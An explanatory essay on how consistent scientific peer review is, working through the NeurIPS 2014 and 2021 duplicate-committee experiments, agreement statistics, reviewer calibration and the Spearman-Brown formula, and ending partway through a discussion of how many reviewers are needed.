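# The reliability of scientific peer review, and what it implies for judging research without a clear test of quality

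## What peer review judges, and why no simple test settles it

Peer review is the practice of asking experts in a field to judge research before a journal publishes it, a conference presents it or a funder pays for it. These reviewers, or referees, are usually unpaid volunteers, and authors rarely learn their names. They have two distinct jobs, which are to look for mistakes and to advise an editor or committee on whether the work deserves space and attention that could go to someone else's.

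Some of the best evidence on how well peer review works comes from machine learning, the part of computer science that builds systems which learn from data. Researchers in the field publish mostly at large annual conferences. One of the largest, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees to see whether they would make the same decisions. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) estimate that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the review were rerun. How to interpret that estimate depends on what the committees were trying to decide and how they decided it.

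### From submission to decision

Authors had until 6 May 2026 to submit a full paper and learned the outcome on 24 September, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026). They remove their names from the paper before submitting it. Reviewers bid on the submissions they would like to read, and matching software uses the bids to assign papers. The program chairs relied less on bids in 2025 because they were worried about collusion rings, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

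Each paper goes to three or four reviewers and to an area chair, the senior committee member who reads the reviews and recommends a decision. In 2026, the reviewing period ran from 29 May to 25 June, according to the NeurIPS (2026) timetable. Reviewers summarise the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and put questions to the authors. Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, they also score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 each, the paper overall from 1 to 6, and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

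In 2026 the area chair also wrote an early "meta-review", a short note telling the authors which objections would decide the outcome. Authors had from 27 July to 3 August to reply, according to the July newsletter from NeurIPS (2026). They may argue and report new results, but they may not upload a revised paper. Reviewers can change their scores in response. The reviewers and area chair then continue the discussion without the authors. The 2025 chairs noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end the exchange with the authors, while staying silent or critical in the private discussion.

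Acceptance decisions involve more than averaging the scores. Area chairs are told to give more weight to reviewers' comments than to their scores, and they may overrule even unanimous reviewers if they write a justification as long as a full review. Senior area chairs then compare decisions across the area chairs they oversee. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers tell area chairs that how they combine reviews "largely determines our program".

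NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions: 414 of 1,678 in 2014, 2,334 of 9,122 in 2021 and 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025. The conference has no declared quota, reviewers need not match the acceptance rate among the papers they review, and the 2025 chairs wrote that space had played a negligible role. But submissions grew almost thirteenfold over those eleven years while the acceptance rate hardly changed, which would be quite a coincidence if committees held each paper to a fixed standard. They probably compare papers with one another and with those accepted in earlier years. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, one area chair describes having to defend a paper that all its reviewers had scored favourably, because its scores were below the average for papers recommended for acceptance that year.

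Journals review papers in much the same way as conferences, but journals in the field accept work on a rolling schedule (NeurIPS, 2026). An editor fills the area chair's role and can send a paper back for revision more than once, so that the paper improves during review. A few journals review only for technical correctness and leave readers to judge importance; Beygelzimer and colleagues mention PLOS One as an example. Grant panels have a harder task because they rank proposals for research that nobody has done yet, and how far down the ranking they can fund depends on the budget.

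### What a simple test would look like

A completed Sudoku, by contrast, is right if it keeps the printed clues and each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine small boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. A child or a program can check this, and two people who get different answers can find out which of them made a mistake. A test like this is a verification predicate, which takes a piece of work and returns yes or no, with the same answer for everyone who runs it correctly.

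Factorisation also has a simple test. Finding that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97 takes some searching, but checking it takes one multiplication. Formal proofs take the idea much further. A computer-checked proof spells out every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives proofs checked in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, as an example of work that is hard to produce and comparatively simple to verify.

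Where a clear test exists, it does not matter who did the work, so a correct factorisation is as good from a stranger as from a professor. *LLM verification* (2025), a post by the economist Tom Cunningham, concludes more generally that with a perfect test for quality "we wouldn't need to rely on reputation at all". But a test checks only what it was designed to check. Lean, for example, will pass a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has any reason to care about.

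A task is *crisp* if it has a verification predicate and *fuzzy* if it lacks one. The terms come from research on supervising AI systems, where the distinction matters because developers can train a system far more easily on work they can check. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) credit the distinction to the AI researcher Jan Leike, treat it as a spectrum, and note that fuzzy tasks need not be difficult. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy task, since nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer correct, yet people rarely disagree about it. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment on them is systematically flawed.

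### The NeurIPS scale

The 2014 NeurIPS scoring scale shows how far conference reviewing is from the Sudoku case. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme that year, reprint it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). A reviewer who gave a 10 was calling the submission "a seminal paper for the ages" and declaring that they might never review for NeurIPS again if the committee rejected it. A 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold, and a 1 meant "trivial or wrong or known".

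The low end of this scale is much closer to having a clear test than the high end. A reviewer can show that a result is wrong or find an earlier paper that reported it, but no reviewer in the summer of 2014 could check whether a paper was "for the ages." The instructions told reviewers to make absolute judgments, but also defined the top three scores by percentile (a 10 was for the best 5% of accepted papers). Most reviewers had four papers and could not have seen the several hundred that the committee would accept.

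The number was based on four criteria that NeurIPS still uses. Quality means technical soundness, or whether the claims have good support. Clarity is whether an informed reader can follow the paper and, ideally, reproduce the results. Originality is what the work adds to earlier work. Significance is whether the results matter and whether others will build on them. A paper can meet three of these criteria and fail the fourth. In its current reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which divides data with a straight line, cannot reproduce a curved boundary. The proof can be rigorous and clear, and the result matters a great deal, but it is not original because readers already know it or would not be surprised by it.

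### Three ways to be without a predicate

Calling paper quality subjective conflates several different problems. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares sorting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the second group in each case includes many different things. For reviewing, it is enough to distinguish three kinds of hard-to-verify task.

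Sometimes people have not agreed on the criteria, or on how much each should count. Suppose two reviewers both give paper A 4 for quality and 2 for significance, and paper B 2 for quality and 4 for significance. One reviewer puts 70% of the weight on quality, and the other puts 70% on significance. The first scores A 3.4 and B 2.6, while the second scores A 2.6 and B 3.4, so they recommend opposite decisions even though neither has misjudged anything. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that some of the disagreement in 2014 arose this way, because reviewers had to discuss four criteria but sum them up in a single number. They proposed scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores by a rule the committee would agree in advance. The 2026 form has separate scores, but each reviewer still chooses the overall number.

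In other cases everyone agrees on the criterion, but only later events can show whether the work meets it. For example, it takes some years to find out whether other researchers will use a method, and a surprising finding has to be tested again to see whether it replicates (turns up again when someone else repeats the experiment). The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common view that even peer review is often not enough to show how much impact an idea will have, and that this becomes clear only with time.

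Sometimes reviewers agree on the criterion and it could be settled today, but the check takes too long. An eighty-page proof is either valid or not, and a specialist with a free month could probably find out which, but a volunteer with three other papers to read will not have time. NeurIPS openly accepts this, telling reviewers of theory papers that they are "not expected to verify every line" but should examine the core arguments closely enough to reach a high level of confidence.

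*Benchmarking Real Work*, another LessWrong post, similarly separates tasks with unclear goals from tasks whose goals are clear but whose success is hard to check. The hard checks are worth dividing again because the remedies differ. More money or reviewer time will get a long proof checked, but it won't let anyone count a paper's 2033 citations sooner. A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* singles out the expensive checks for a similar reason, expecting machines to take them over much sooner than the rest. When the criteria are unsettled, neither checking nor waiting helps until people decide what they want. NeurIPS has been trying to get its area chairs to decide, through forums before the 2026 deadline where they could define standards for their own subfields.

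None of the four criteria fits neatly under one heading. Quality comes closest to being something that can be settled with enough effort, at least for proofs and for code that someone could run again. But under the current reviewer guidelines, the standard for a good assumption in a theory paper varies with the type of contribution, which is a matter of convention, and whether an experimental result holds up elsewhere can't be known until someone tries to replicate it.

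Originality is also partly a question of fact. A long enough search would establish whether somebody has already published the result, and NeurIPS will not reject a 2026 submission on the basis of a comparison with papers that appeared online after 1 March. How different a paper must be to count as new is a matter of judgment, and the guidance on it has changed. The first question in the 2014 guidance was whether the problems or approaches were new. By 2026 NeurIPS was telling reviewers that fresh insight from evaluating existing methods was equally valuable.

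Judging significance is mostly forecasting. Whether others are likely to build on the work could be scored later, but whether the results are important depends on what the reader thinks the field is for. Judging clarity is perhaps closest to recognizing a bus in a photograph, because readers can often tell a clear paper from a muddled one without a rule. They may still differ over which audience it should be clear to. The strictest version of the criterion, whether an expert could reproduce the results from the text, can be tested by anyone willing to spend weeks on it.

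Some of what reviewers judge can be checked against facts now, and some can be checked only later. For the rest, there may be no fact beyond what the community decides to value. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran into this last difficulty in *TASTE* when they tested how well AI models judge research proposals. They had to treat human preferences as the correct answers, and the humans often disagreed.

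### Agreeing and being right

Research on peer review often uses three measures that are easy to confuse. Consistency is how often two independent committees make the same accept or reject decision on the same paper. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers. It ranges from 0, when scores depend only on who reviewed the papers, to 1, when papers differ and every reviewer of a given paper gives it the same score. Validity is how well a score tracks what it is meant to measure, such as correctness or later influence. Researchers can compute consistency and reliability from the reviews alone, but they need outside evidence to measure validity.

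To illustrate why the difference matters, Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references they contain. The committees would always agree, but their decisions would be worthless. Counting references is a good verification predicate, since everyone who counts gets the same answer, but it tests for the wrong property. Anyone who wants a precise substitute for reviewers' judgment has to show that it measures something worth having.

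Real experts can be in the same position as the reference-counters without knowing it. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. If a paper in 1880 had assumed that the aether existed, two committees of physicists would presumably have agreed that this assumption was sound. Averaging more of their scores would not have removed this shared error.

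Cortes and Lawrence think that if two committees decide differently about the same paper, they cannot both be correct. That holds when there is a right answer. It is less clear when the committees only weigh rigour and importance differently, because neither has necessarily made a mistake. Cortes and Lawrence also doubt that consistency is worth pursuing for its own sake. Committees will always make errors, and a good but unfashionable paper has some chance of being accepted if those errors vary between committees, but none if every committee makes the same one.

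## Would a second committee make the same decisions?

The most direct evidence comes from the two NeurIPS experiments. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first in 2014 with a tenth of the submissions, and the 2021 chairs ran the second with about five times as many papers. (The conference's short name in 2014 was NIPS, which is why early commentary uses it.)

### The 2014 experiment

The 2014 chairs picked 170 submissions at random for two committees to judge separately. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that each committee had experts in every subject. Both committees took each paper through the whole process, from first reviews to final video calls, and its authors replied separately to each committee. The conference took any paper that either committee accepted.

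Before the results were in, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. On SciCast, a forecasting site for science and technology, the median guess was around 30%.

Four papers dropped out. Of the remaining 166, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The first committee accepted 21 that the second rejected, and the second accepted 22 that the first rejected. The committees therefore disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, which was very close to Cortes's prediction.

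The design's one obvious weakness was that the area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates. Cortes and Lawrence concede that the chairs may have been a little easier on those papers. The committees accepted 25.6% of the duplicated papers and 23.1% of the other submissions, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### The 2021 experiment

In 2021 nobody on the committees knew which papers were being reviewed twice. The chairs wanted to see how people normally review, and reviewers who know that a second team has the same paper may take more or less care than usual. Beygelzimer and colleagues gave the copies paper numbers left over from withdrawn abstracts, so that the numbering would not reveal them. The papers' authors had to know, because they would receive two sets of reviews. The chairs emailed them just before the reviews came out and asked them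 to answer each set independently and keep the experiment confidential.

The 2021 chairs also split the committee differently. The 2014 chairs had divided it once for all 170 papers, so a specialist on one side could review only that side's copies. To make suitable reviewers easier to find, the 2021 chairs made a new division for each paper, so "the first committee" in 2021 is a different group of people for each paper. Each duplicated paper got two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, all randomly assigned to one copy or the other. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs, so nobody oversaw both copies.

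When the first reviews came out, 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration. One committee's approval was again enough for acceptance, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. Because of the experiment, the conference accepted 92 papers it would otherwise have rejected. The chairs rejected four because of fatal flaws.

| Outcome | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
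| Only the first accepted | 21 | 107 |
| Only the second accepted | 22 | 96 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | left out | 118 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The 2021 committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%.

### One set of counts, several percentages

In 2014 the two committees agreed on about three quarters of the 166 papers and disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Those 43 papers made up a much larger share of the acceptances. The committees made 87 acceptances between them, and 43 of these, or 49%, went to papers that the other committee rejected.

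Agreement looks high mainly because most papers get rejected. In 2014, the second committee agreed with the first on 123 papers, or 74% of the total. It would have agreed on just as many if it had rejected every paper, because the first committee rejected 123.

A percentage of agreement therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, usually the percentage for two committees that choose at random. If each accepts a share *p* of the papers, the chance that the first accepts a given paper and the second rejects it is *p*(1 − *p*). The reverse is equally likely, so random committees disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the papers. That is 37.5% with a quarter accepted, as in 2014, and 35.1% with 22.7% accepted, as in 2021. The real committees disagreed less than this in both years, but their disagreement rates were closer to the random figure than to zero.

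The flip rate is the share of papers accepted by one committee that a second committee would reject. It equals the disagreement rate divided by 2*p*, where *p* is the acceptance rate, because only accepted papers count in the denominator. In 2021 the flip rate was 203 out of 401 acceptances, or 50.6%. If committees decided at random, it would be 1 − *p*, because the second committee would be equally likely to reject any paper.

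Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, puts the two baselines on one scale. It takes the agreement that the committees achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In 2014 the committees agreed on 0.741 of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rates, would both accept 0.069 of them and both reject 0.545, for a total agreement of 0.613 after rounding. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance, 0.128, divided by the maximum possible, 0.387, which gives about 0.33. In 2021 the observed agreement was 0.770 and the chance agreement 0.649, so kappa was about 0.34. Kappa is 0 for committees that guess and 1 for committees that always agree, so NeurIPS was about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement in both years.

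When two committees accept papers at the same rate, kappa is also the fraction by which their disagreement is lower than it would be if they chose papers at random. Beygelzimer and colleagues report it this way, as a 35% improvement on chance. For 2014 they give 31%, slightly below the kappa of 0.33, because they use an acceptance rate of 25%, while the committees accepted 26% of the 166 papers.

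Authors may find it most useful to know how well one committee's decision predicts the other's. In the 2021 experiment, a paper picked at random had a 23% chance of being accepted by a given committee. That chance rose to 49% if the other committee had accepted the paper and fell to 14.9% if it had rejected it (the 2014 figure was 17.5%). One reader of an early blog post on the experiment found the low chance after a rejection reassuring, since it means that a rejected paper would probably be rejected again. But most submissions are rejected anyway, so a rejection lowers a paper's chance less than it seems to.

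Beygelzimer and colleagues also compared the average scores that the two committees gave each paper, and found that several weeks of replies and discussion hardly brought the scores closer. The correlation, which is 1 when the scores line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.575 when the first reviews came out and 0.586 at the end.

### Half the list, or 60% of it?

The public argument about the 2014 experiment started from slightly wrong numbers. In *the nips experiment*, a blog post from the week after the conference, Price (2014) objected that the 26% figure made the committees look more consistent than they were. Price estimated that each committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted, but the actual figure was 49.5%. Price knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers but did not have the full table, and assumed that each had accepted 22.5%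 of its papers, the conference's target. That would have meant 37 or 38 acceptances per committee, with 21 or 22 of those rejected by the other. The committees had actually accepted 43 and 44 papers.

The higher figure spread to other accounts of the experiment. *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), a post on the widely read theory blog Computational Complexity, repeated Price's reconstruction, in which only about 16 papers were accepted by both committees, instead of 22. Langford's *The NIPS experiment* (2015) called the flip rate "arbitrariness" and put it at about 60%.

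The correction matters less than it might seem, because the experiment was too small to measure the flip rate precisely. Only 65 of the 166 papers were accepted by at least one committee. Lawrence (2015), in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, estimated the uncertainty with a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible division of papers among three outcomes (both accept, both reject, split decision) as equally likely, then updates on the observed counts. It estimates that a new committee would keep between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers, a flip rate of 36% to 62%. That range includes both Price's 57% and Langford's 60%. The same method applied to the 2021 counts gives a flip rate of roughly 45% to 57%, so the second experiment is much better evidence that the rate is about half.

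Langford was struck that the 60% disagreement was much closer to the 78% expected from random decisions than to zero. This still holds with the corrected figures of 49.5% and 74%. But Langford did not think it showed the process to be unfair, since a lottery is also fair in a sense. Langford also did not want conferences to aim for zero disagreement, because committees could achieve that with a worthless rule, such as counting references.

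In *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (Windows on Theory, 2014), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak doubted that there was a correct list of papers to accept. Barak argued that papers have different merits which appeal to different people, and that the committee's job is to put together a varied and stimulating programme, which two committees would naturally do differently. Perfect agreement would have worried Barak more, as a sign of groupthink. Lawrence added in the comments that the chairs had checked the split decisions for fatal flaws that only the rejecting committee had noticed, and had found none.

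That supports Barak's view, at least for 2014. (In 2021, as the four late rejections show, one committee sometimes caught a serious error that the other had missed.) But even if nobody made a mistake, an acceptance is weaker evidence about a paper than people tend to assume. Price thought universities should reconsider how much weight they give acceptances in hiring and tenure decisions, and that advice holds whether the committees differ because of error or taste.

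### What happens when a conference gets choosier

Langford observed that if a conference had room for only one paper, a second committee would almost certainly choose a different one. Beygelzimer and colleagues could use the 2021 data to test less extreme cut-offs, both stricter and more generous than the actual one, because area chairs had marked whether each decision was firm or could move up or down a level.

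| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Flip rate | Flip rate if random | Improvement on random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
| All except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

The flip rate rises with selectivity even for committees that choose at random, so the last column is the fairer comparison. The figure in that column still gets worse as the conference becomes more selective. It stays at 35% as the conference becomes less selective, so accepting more papers lowers the flip rate only about as much as it would for committees choosing at random.

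The top row covers the papers that NeurIPS chooses for a full talk (an "oral") or a short slot (a "spotlight"). Most accepted papers get only a poster. Of the 882 papers, one set of committees chose 29 for orals and spotlights, and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists. Random choice would have produced about one.

*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the first report on the results by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, found that of the 48 spotlights chosen by either committee, the other committee rejected 26 (54%). The rate for ordinary posters was 51%, so papers chosen as spotlights were no less likely to be rejected by the other committee. All six orals were accepted by the other committee, but only as posters. The chairs suggest that choosing what to highlight may be more subjective than scoring, because it also depends on what will interest a broad audience.

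Committees also disagree for a statistical reason. Lawrence points out that paper quality is a continuum and that the cut-off often falls where papers are most concentrated. When the acceptance rate is low, many more papers could be accepted by mistake than wrongly rejected, so a small amount of inconsistency in judging them can change a large share of the accepted papers.

Ethics flags were about as inconsistent as the spotlights. Reviewers in 2021 could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with three in common. Kappa was only about 0.1, so the rarity of flags does not alone explain the low overlap. Beygelzimer and colleagues attributed the low overlap to reviewers being unsure which papers to flag.

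Price suggested a simple rule of thumb for the 2014 result, in which each committee rejects the worse half of the submissions and tosses a coin for each of the rest. For 166 papers, this predicts about 21 double acceptances, 41 or 42 split decisions and 104 double rejections. The real counts were 22, 43 and 101, which is a closer match than Price could have known from the reconstructed table. But the table doesn't rule out other explanations. Price showed that the committees could disagree just as much if a small group of papers were certain to be accepted and chance decided the rest.

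A smaller experiment helps to choose between them. Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, had two committees of 12 people review all 51 submissions to one track of the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms. Each aimed to accept 24%, and their lists overlapped by 58%, or about seven of twelve papers. Bast reports in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the committees agreed well on the lowest-rated papers. One committee clearly rejected 20 papers and the other 17, and none of these came close to acceptance by the other committee. Nine papers got top marks from every reviewer on at least one committee. The other committee rejected four of these, and only two got top marks from every reviewer on both committees.

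With 51 papers this is only suggestive, but it fits Price's coin-tossing rule better than the alternative, in which the top papers are certain to be accepted. In *Arbitrariness of peer review*, François (2015) turned the rule into a statistical model called "reject or flip a coin". Using the 60% flip rate, François estimated that 56% of submissions met basic standards, and argued that accepting close to that share would reduce the flip rate towards zero.

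The 2021 results are less encouraging. When the model is fitted to those counts, it puts about 46% of papers above the basic standard. Accepting 34% of submissions should then lower the flip rate to about 25%, but the table above shows 42.7%. Committees evidently do not share a sharp minimum standard, and some papers that one area chair nearly accepted would still be rejected by another committee.

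### Near misses, missing replies and withdrawn papers

Many of the split decisions were close. Beygelzimer and colleagues also counted disagreements more leniently, treating a rejection as agreeing with a poster acceptance that the other area chair was willing to move down, and a rejection that could move up as agreeing with a firm poster acceptance. This lowered the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%, removing about 60 of the 203 cases. In a later survey, area chairs and senior area chairs said that about half of the split decisions could have gone either way.

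The 16% is not comparable with the 35.1% random baseline, because random committees would also disagree less often under a more forgiving definition of agreement. The gentler count also changes nothing for authors, who get no partial credit for nearly making it. Some disagreements were not close. In 24 cases, everyone on one committee wanted to accept the paper and everyone on the other wanted to reject it.

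Some authors told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the better-scored copy. This could make the committees look less consistent than they normally are, since a paper that nobody defends is easier to reject. But only two of the 50 papers were accepted, so these papers can explain very few of the split decisions.

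Less visible differences in effort may have mattered more. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated copies, compared with 25.8% of the papers outside the experiment, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues think the authors' behaviour may explain it.

The 2021 total includes 118 withdrawn papers, in effect counting them as rejected by both committees. This is reasonable, because authors were most likely to give up when both copies were doing badly. But the 2014 figures leave out the four papers that dropped out. Leaving the withdrawn papers out of the 2021 figures as well raises disagreement from 23.0% to 26.6% and lowers kappa from 0.34 to 0.31. The flip rate stays at 50.6%, because neither committee had accepted any of the withdrawn papers.

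The apparent improvement on the 25.9% disagreement rate of 2014 therefore disappears. Submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers had complained that this growth was making the process noisier, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence of a serious decline in consistency.

### Since 2021

No conference appears to have given the same papers to two full committees since then. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker mention the two NeurIPS experiments in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) and urge ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations, another of the field's largest) to run its own. One obstacle is the extra work, since the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the committee's load. Bast dismisses this objection, arguing that computer science has so many conferences that an occasional experiment at one of them would hardly add to the total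 load.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. The organisers randomly assigned reviewers either to a rule that banned large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, or to one that allowed limited help from them. The rule had almost no effect on decisions. Because each paper had only one committee, the experiment compares averages and cannot show whether a second committee would have made the same decision about the same paper.

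The closest recent equivalent comes from research funding. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, used two procedures in parallel to judge all 140 proposals submitted to a 2024 humanities and social science call. In one, its staff removed about half of the proposals and a panel of eight experts chose from the rest. In the other, the applicants scored one another's proposals. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026) report in *Applicants as reviewers* that the panel chose eleven proposals and the applicants chose ten, with three in common. That gives a kappa of about 0.23, lower than at NeurIPS, but the two procedures differed in much more than who was judging. Butters and colleagues also resampled the applicants' scores 500 times to see how stable their choices were. On average, between five and six of the ten winners remained winners.

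The only evidence for ICLR is a simulation. Arbuzov and colleagues used the public first-round scores to estimate how much reviewers of the same paper differ, then simulated each year's conference twice with different reviewers. If each run accepts the top 32% of papers by average score, the second run accepts 56% of the papers the first run accepted in 2023, but only 47% in 2027. Kappa falls from about 0.36, which is close to the NeurIPS figures, to about 0.22.

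ICLR had eight times as many papers under review in 2027 as in 2023, but Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of the last year's deterioration to how the conference collected its scores. It collected fewer reviews per paper than the year before and used a rating scale with four levels instead of six, which left many papers tied at the cut-off. The simulated committees only average the first scores, whereas real committees also read the authors' replies and argue about the paper. Nobody has measured whether this makes two committees at ICLR more likely to agree.

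## How much of a score comes from the paper?

Reviewers' scores differ because papers differ, because some reviewers are harsher than others, and because reviewers disagree about the same paper. NeurIPS had a statistical model for separating these causes well before the 2014 experiment. John Platt wrote the first version as an area chair in 2002, to correct for harsh and generous reviewers. The 2013 chairs, Zoubin Ghahramani and Max Welling, rebuilt it with their programme manager, Hong Ge. In 2014 the area chairs saw both the original and corrected scores for every review.

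### The calibration model

*Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014), a blog post from that August, writes each score as a sum of three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer offset + reviewer's own opinion

Shared quality belongs to the paper and is the same for all its reviewers. The offset is a reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and is the same for every paper that person reviews. The third part is one reviewer's departure from the others on a particular paper. The post attributes it to differences in expertise or perspective, but this part must also include mistakes, because a misreading can't be distinguished from a considered disagreement by the scores alone.

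The conference had about 6,000 reviews, but most reviewers read only four papers, too few to estimate each person's offset reliably. The model therefore assumes that each part of a score follows a bell curve and estimates only how widely that part varies. In the model, two reviewers' scores for the same paper are correlated only because of the paper's shared quality, one reviewer's scores for different papers are correlated only because of that reviewer's offset, and the remaining variation is opinion.

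Lawrence (2024) published the code and fitted values in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*. On the ten-point scale, shared quality has a variance of 1.28, the offset 0.24 and individual opinion 1.27. Variances of independent parts add, so the total is 2.79. The offset makes up about 9% of it and each of the other two about 46%. The square roots of the variances give typical sizes in score points, which are about half a point for the offset and more than one point for individual opinion.

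Calibration removes the offset. Half of the remaining variance, 1.27 out of 2.55, is opinion, which is the basis for Cortes and Lawrence's claim that 50% of the variation in the scores was subjective. Removing the offset barely changed how well the two committees agreed. The correlation between their average scores for the duplicated papers was 0.544 before calibration and 0.546 after it, so harsh reviewers were not the main cause of the disagreement.

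Committees agreed even less about a paper's likely impact. In 2014, reviewers also scored impact, giving 2 to work that might have a major effect on part of the community and 1 to work they thought incremental. The two committees' average impact scores had a correlation of only 0.27. Some of the lower agreement is probably because a two-level scale leaves little room for fine distinctions, but the result also fits the idea that predicting a paper's significance is harder than judging its soundness.

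### From one review to a committee

The scores two reviewers give the same paper have only its shared quality in common, so the expected correlation between them is the variance of shared quality divided by the total variance. This ratio, *r*, is the reliability of a single review. For the calibrated scores of 2014, it is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50.

Now average *k* reviews of one paper by different people. Shared quality is the same in all of them, so averaging leaves its variance unchanged. The opinions are independent, so the variance of their average is only 1/*k* of the variance of one opinion. Taking the variance of a single score as 1, shared quality contributes *r* and opinion contributes (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is

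R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have long used to calculate how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. *R* is also the expected correlation between the average scores of two committees of *k* reviewers each scoring the same papers, so anyone with duplicated reviews can check it.

The formula works well on reviewers' first scores at ICLR. In 2023, two reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.245. From that, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.394 between the average of two reviews and the average of two others. Arbuzov and colleagues found 0.388 among papers with four reviews.

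The 2014 estimate of 0.50 for the reliability of a single review implies a correlation of 0.75 between the two committees' scores, because each committee averaged about three reviews per paper. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.50 as the expected correlation between the committees, which makes 0.55 look like a close match, but 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviews.

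The decisions also point to the lower correlation. If committees accept the quarter of papers with the highest average scores, and those averages follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 would give a flip rate of about 36%, and 0.55 would give about 49%. The actual flip rate in 2014 was 49.5%.

Running the formula backwards gives the reliability that single reviews would need for the committees to agree as much as they did:

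r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With three reviewers and a correlation of 0.55, *r* is 0.29. For NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between final averages was 0.586, and the usual number of reviewers was probably four. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) counted 10,736 public reviews of 2,768 papers from that year, an average of 3.88 each. Four reviewers give an *r* of 0.26, and three would give 0.32. Either way, well under half of the variation in a single score comes from something that a new set of reviewers would also see in the paper.

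### Agreement that stays inside one committee

Chance cannot explain the gap between 0.50 and 0.29. The calibration model predicts a correlation of 0.75, but the measured correlation is 0.55, and with 166 papers that is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.43 and 0.65.

The timing of the scores explains this better. Lawrence's code loads a file of reviews dated 6 September 2014. By then the reviewers had seen the authors' replies and discussed the papers, the chairs had held their video calls, and preliminary decisions were five days old. Reviewers who discuss a paper tend to move their scores closer together, and the calibration model has no term for this. If three reviewers agree on a 7 because one of them persuaded the other two, the model assigns the paper a high shared quality.

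The code also gives the two copies of a duplicated paper separate identification numbers, so it treats them as different papers. "Shared quality" therefore includes anything the reviewers of one copy had in common, including their discussion, their area chair and the authors' reply, all of which are different for a second committee.

Together, the two measurements allow a rough division of the variance in a calibrated score. If each copy had three reviewers, about 36% of the variance was common to both committees, about 14% was common only to the reviewers within one committee, and 50% came from individual reviewers' opinions. The data do not show how much of the 14% came from discussion and how much from other things the reviewers of a copy shared.

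The backward calculation that gave 0.29 assumes that reviewers form their opinions separately, which was no longer true of the final scores, given after discussion. The first scores allow a cleaner estimate. Beygelzimer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between the committees' first scores in 2021, before any discussion. That implies a single-review reliability of 0.25 with four reviewers and 0.31 with three, so the low estimate does not depend on how discussion changed the scores.

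### How many reviewers would be enough?

The formula can also be rearranged to give the number of reviewers needed for any target reliability. When *r* is 0.26, a conference would need 26 reviewers per paper to reach a reliability of 0.9, since 0.9 × 0.74 / (0.26 × 0.1) is 25.6. If single reviews really had a reliability of 0.50, nine reviewers would be enough.

The last column of the table gives the flip rate for a conference that accepts the top quarter of papers by average score, again assuming that the averages follow a bell curve.

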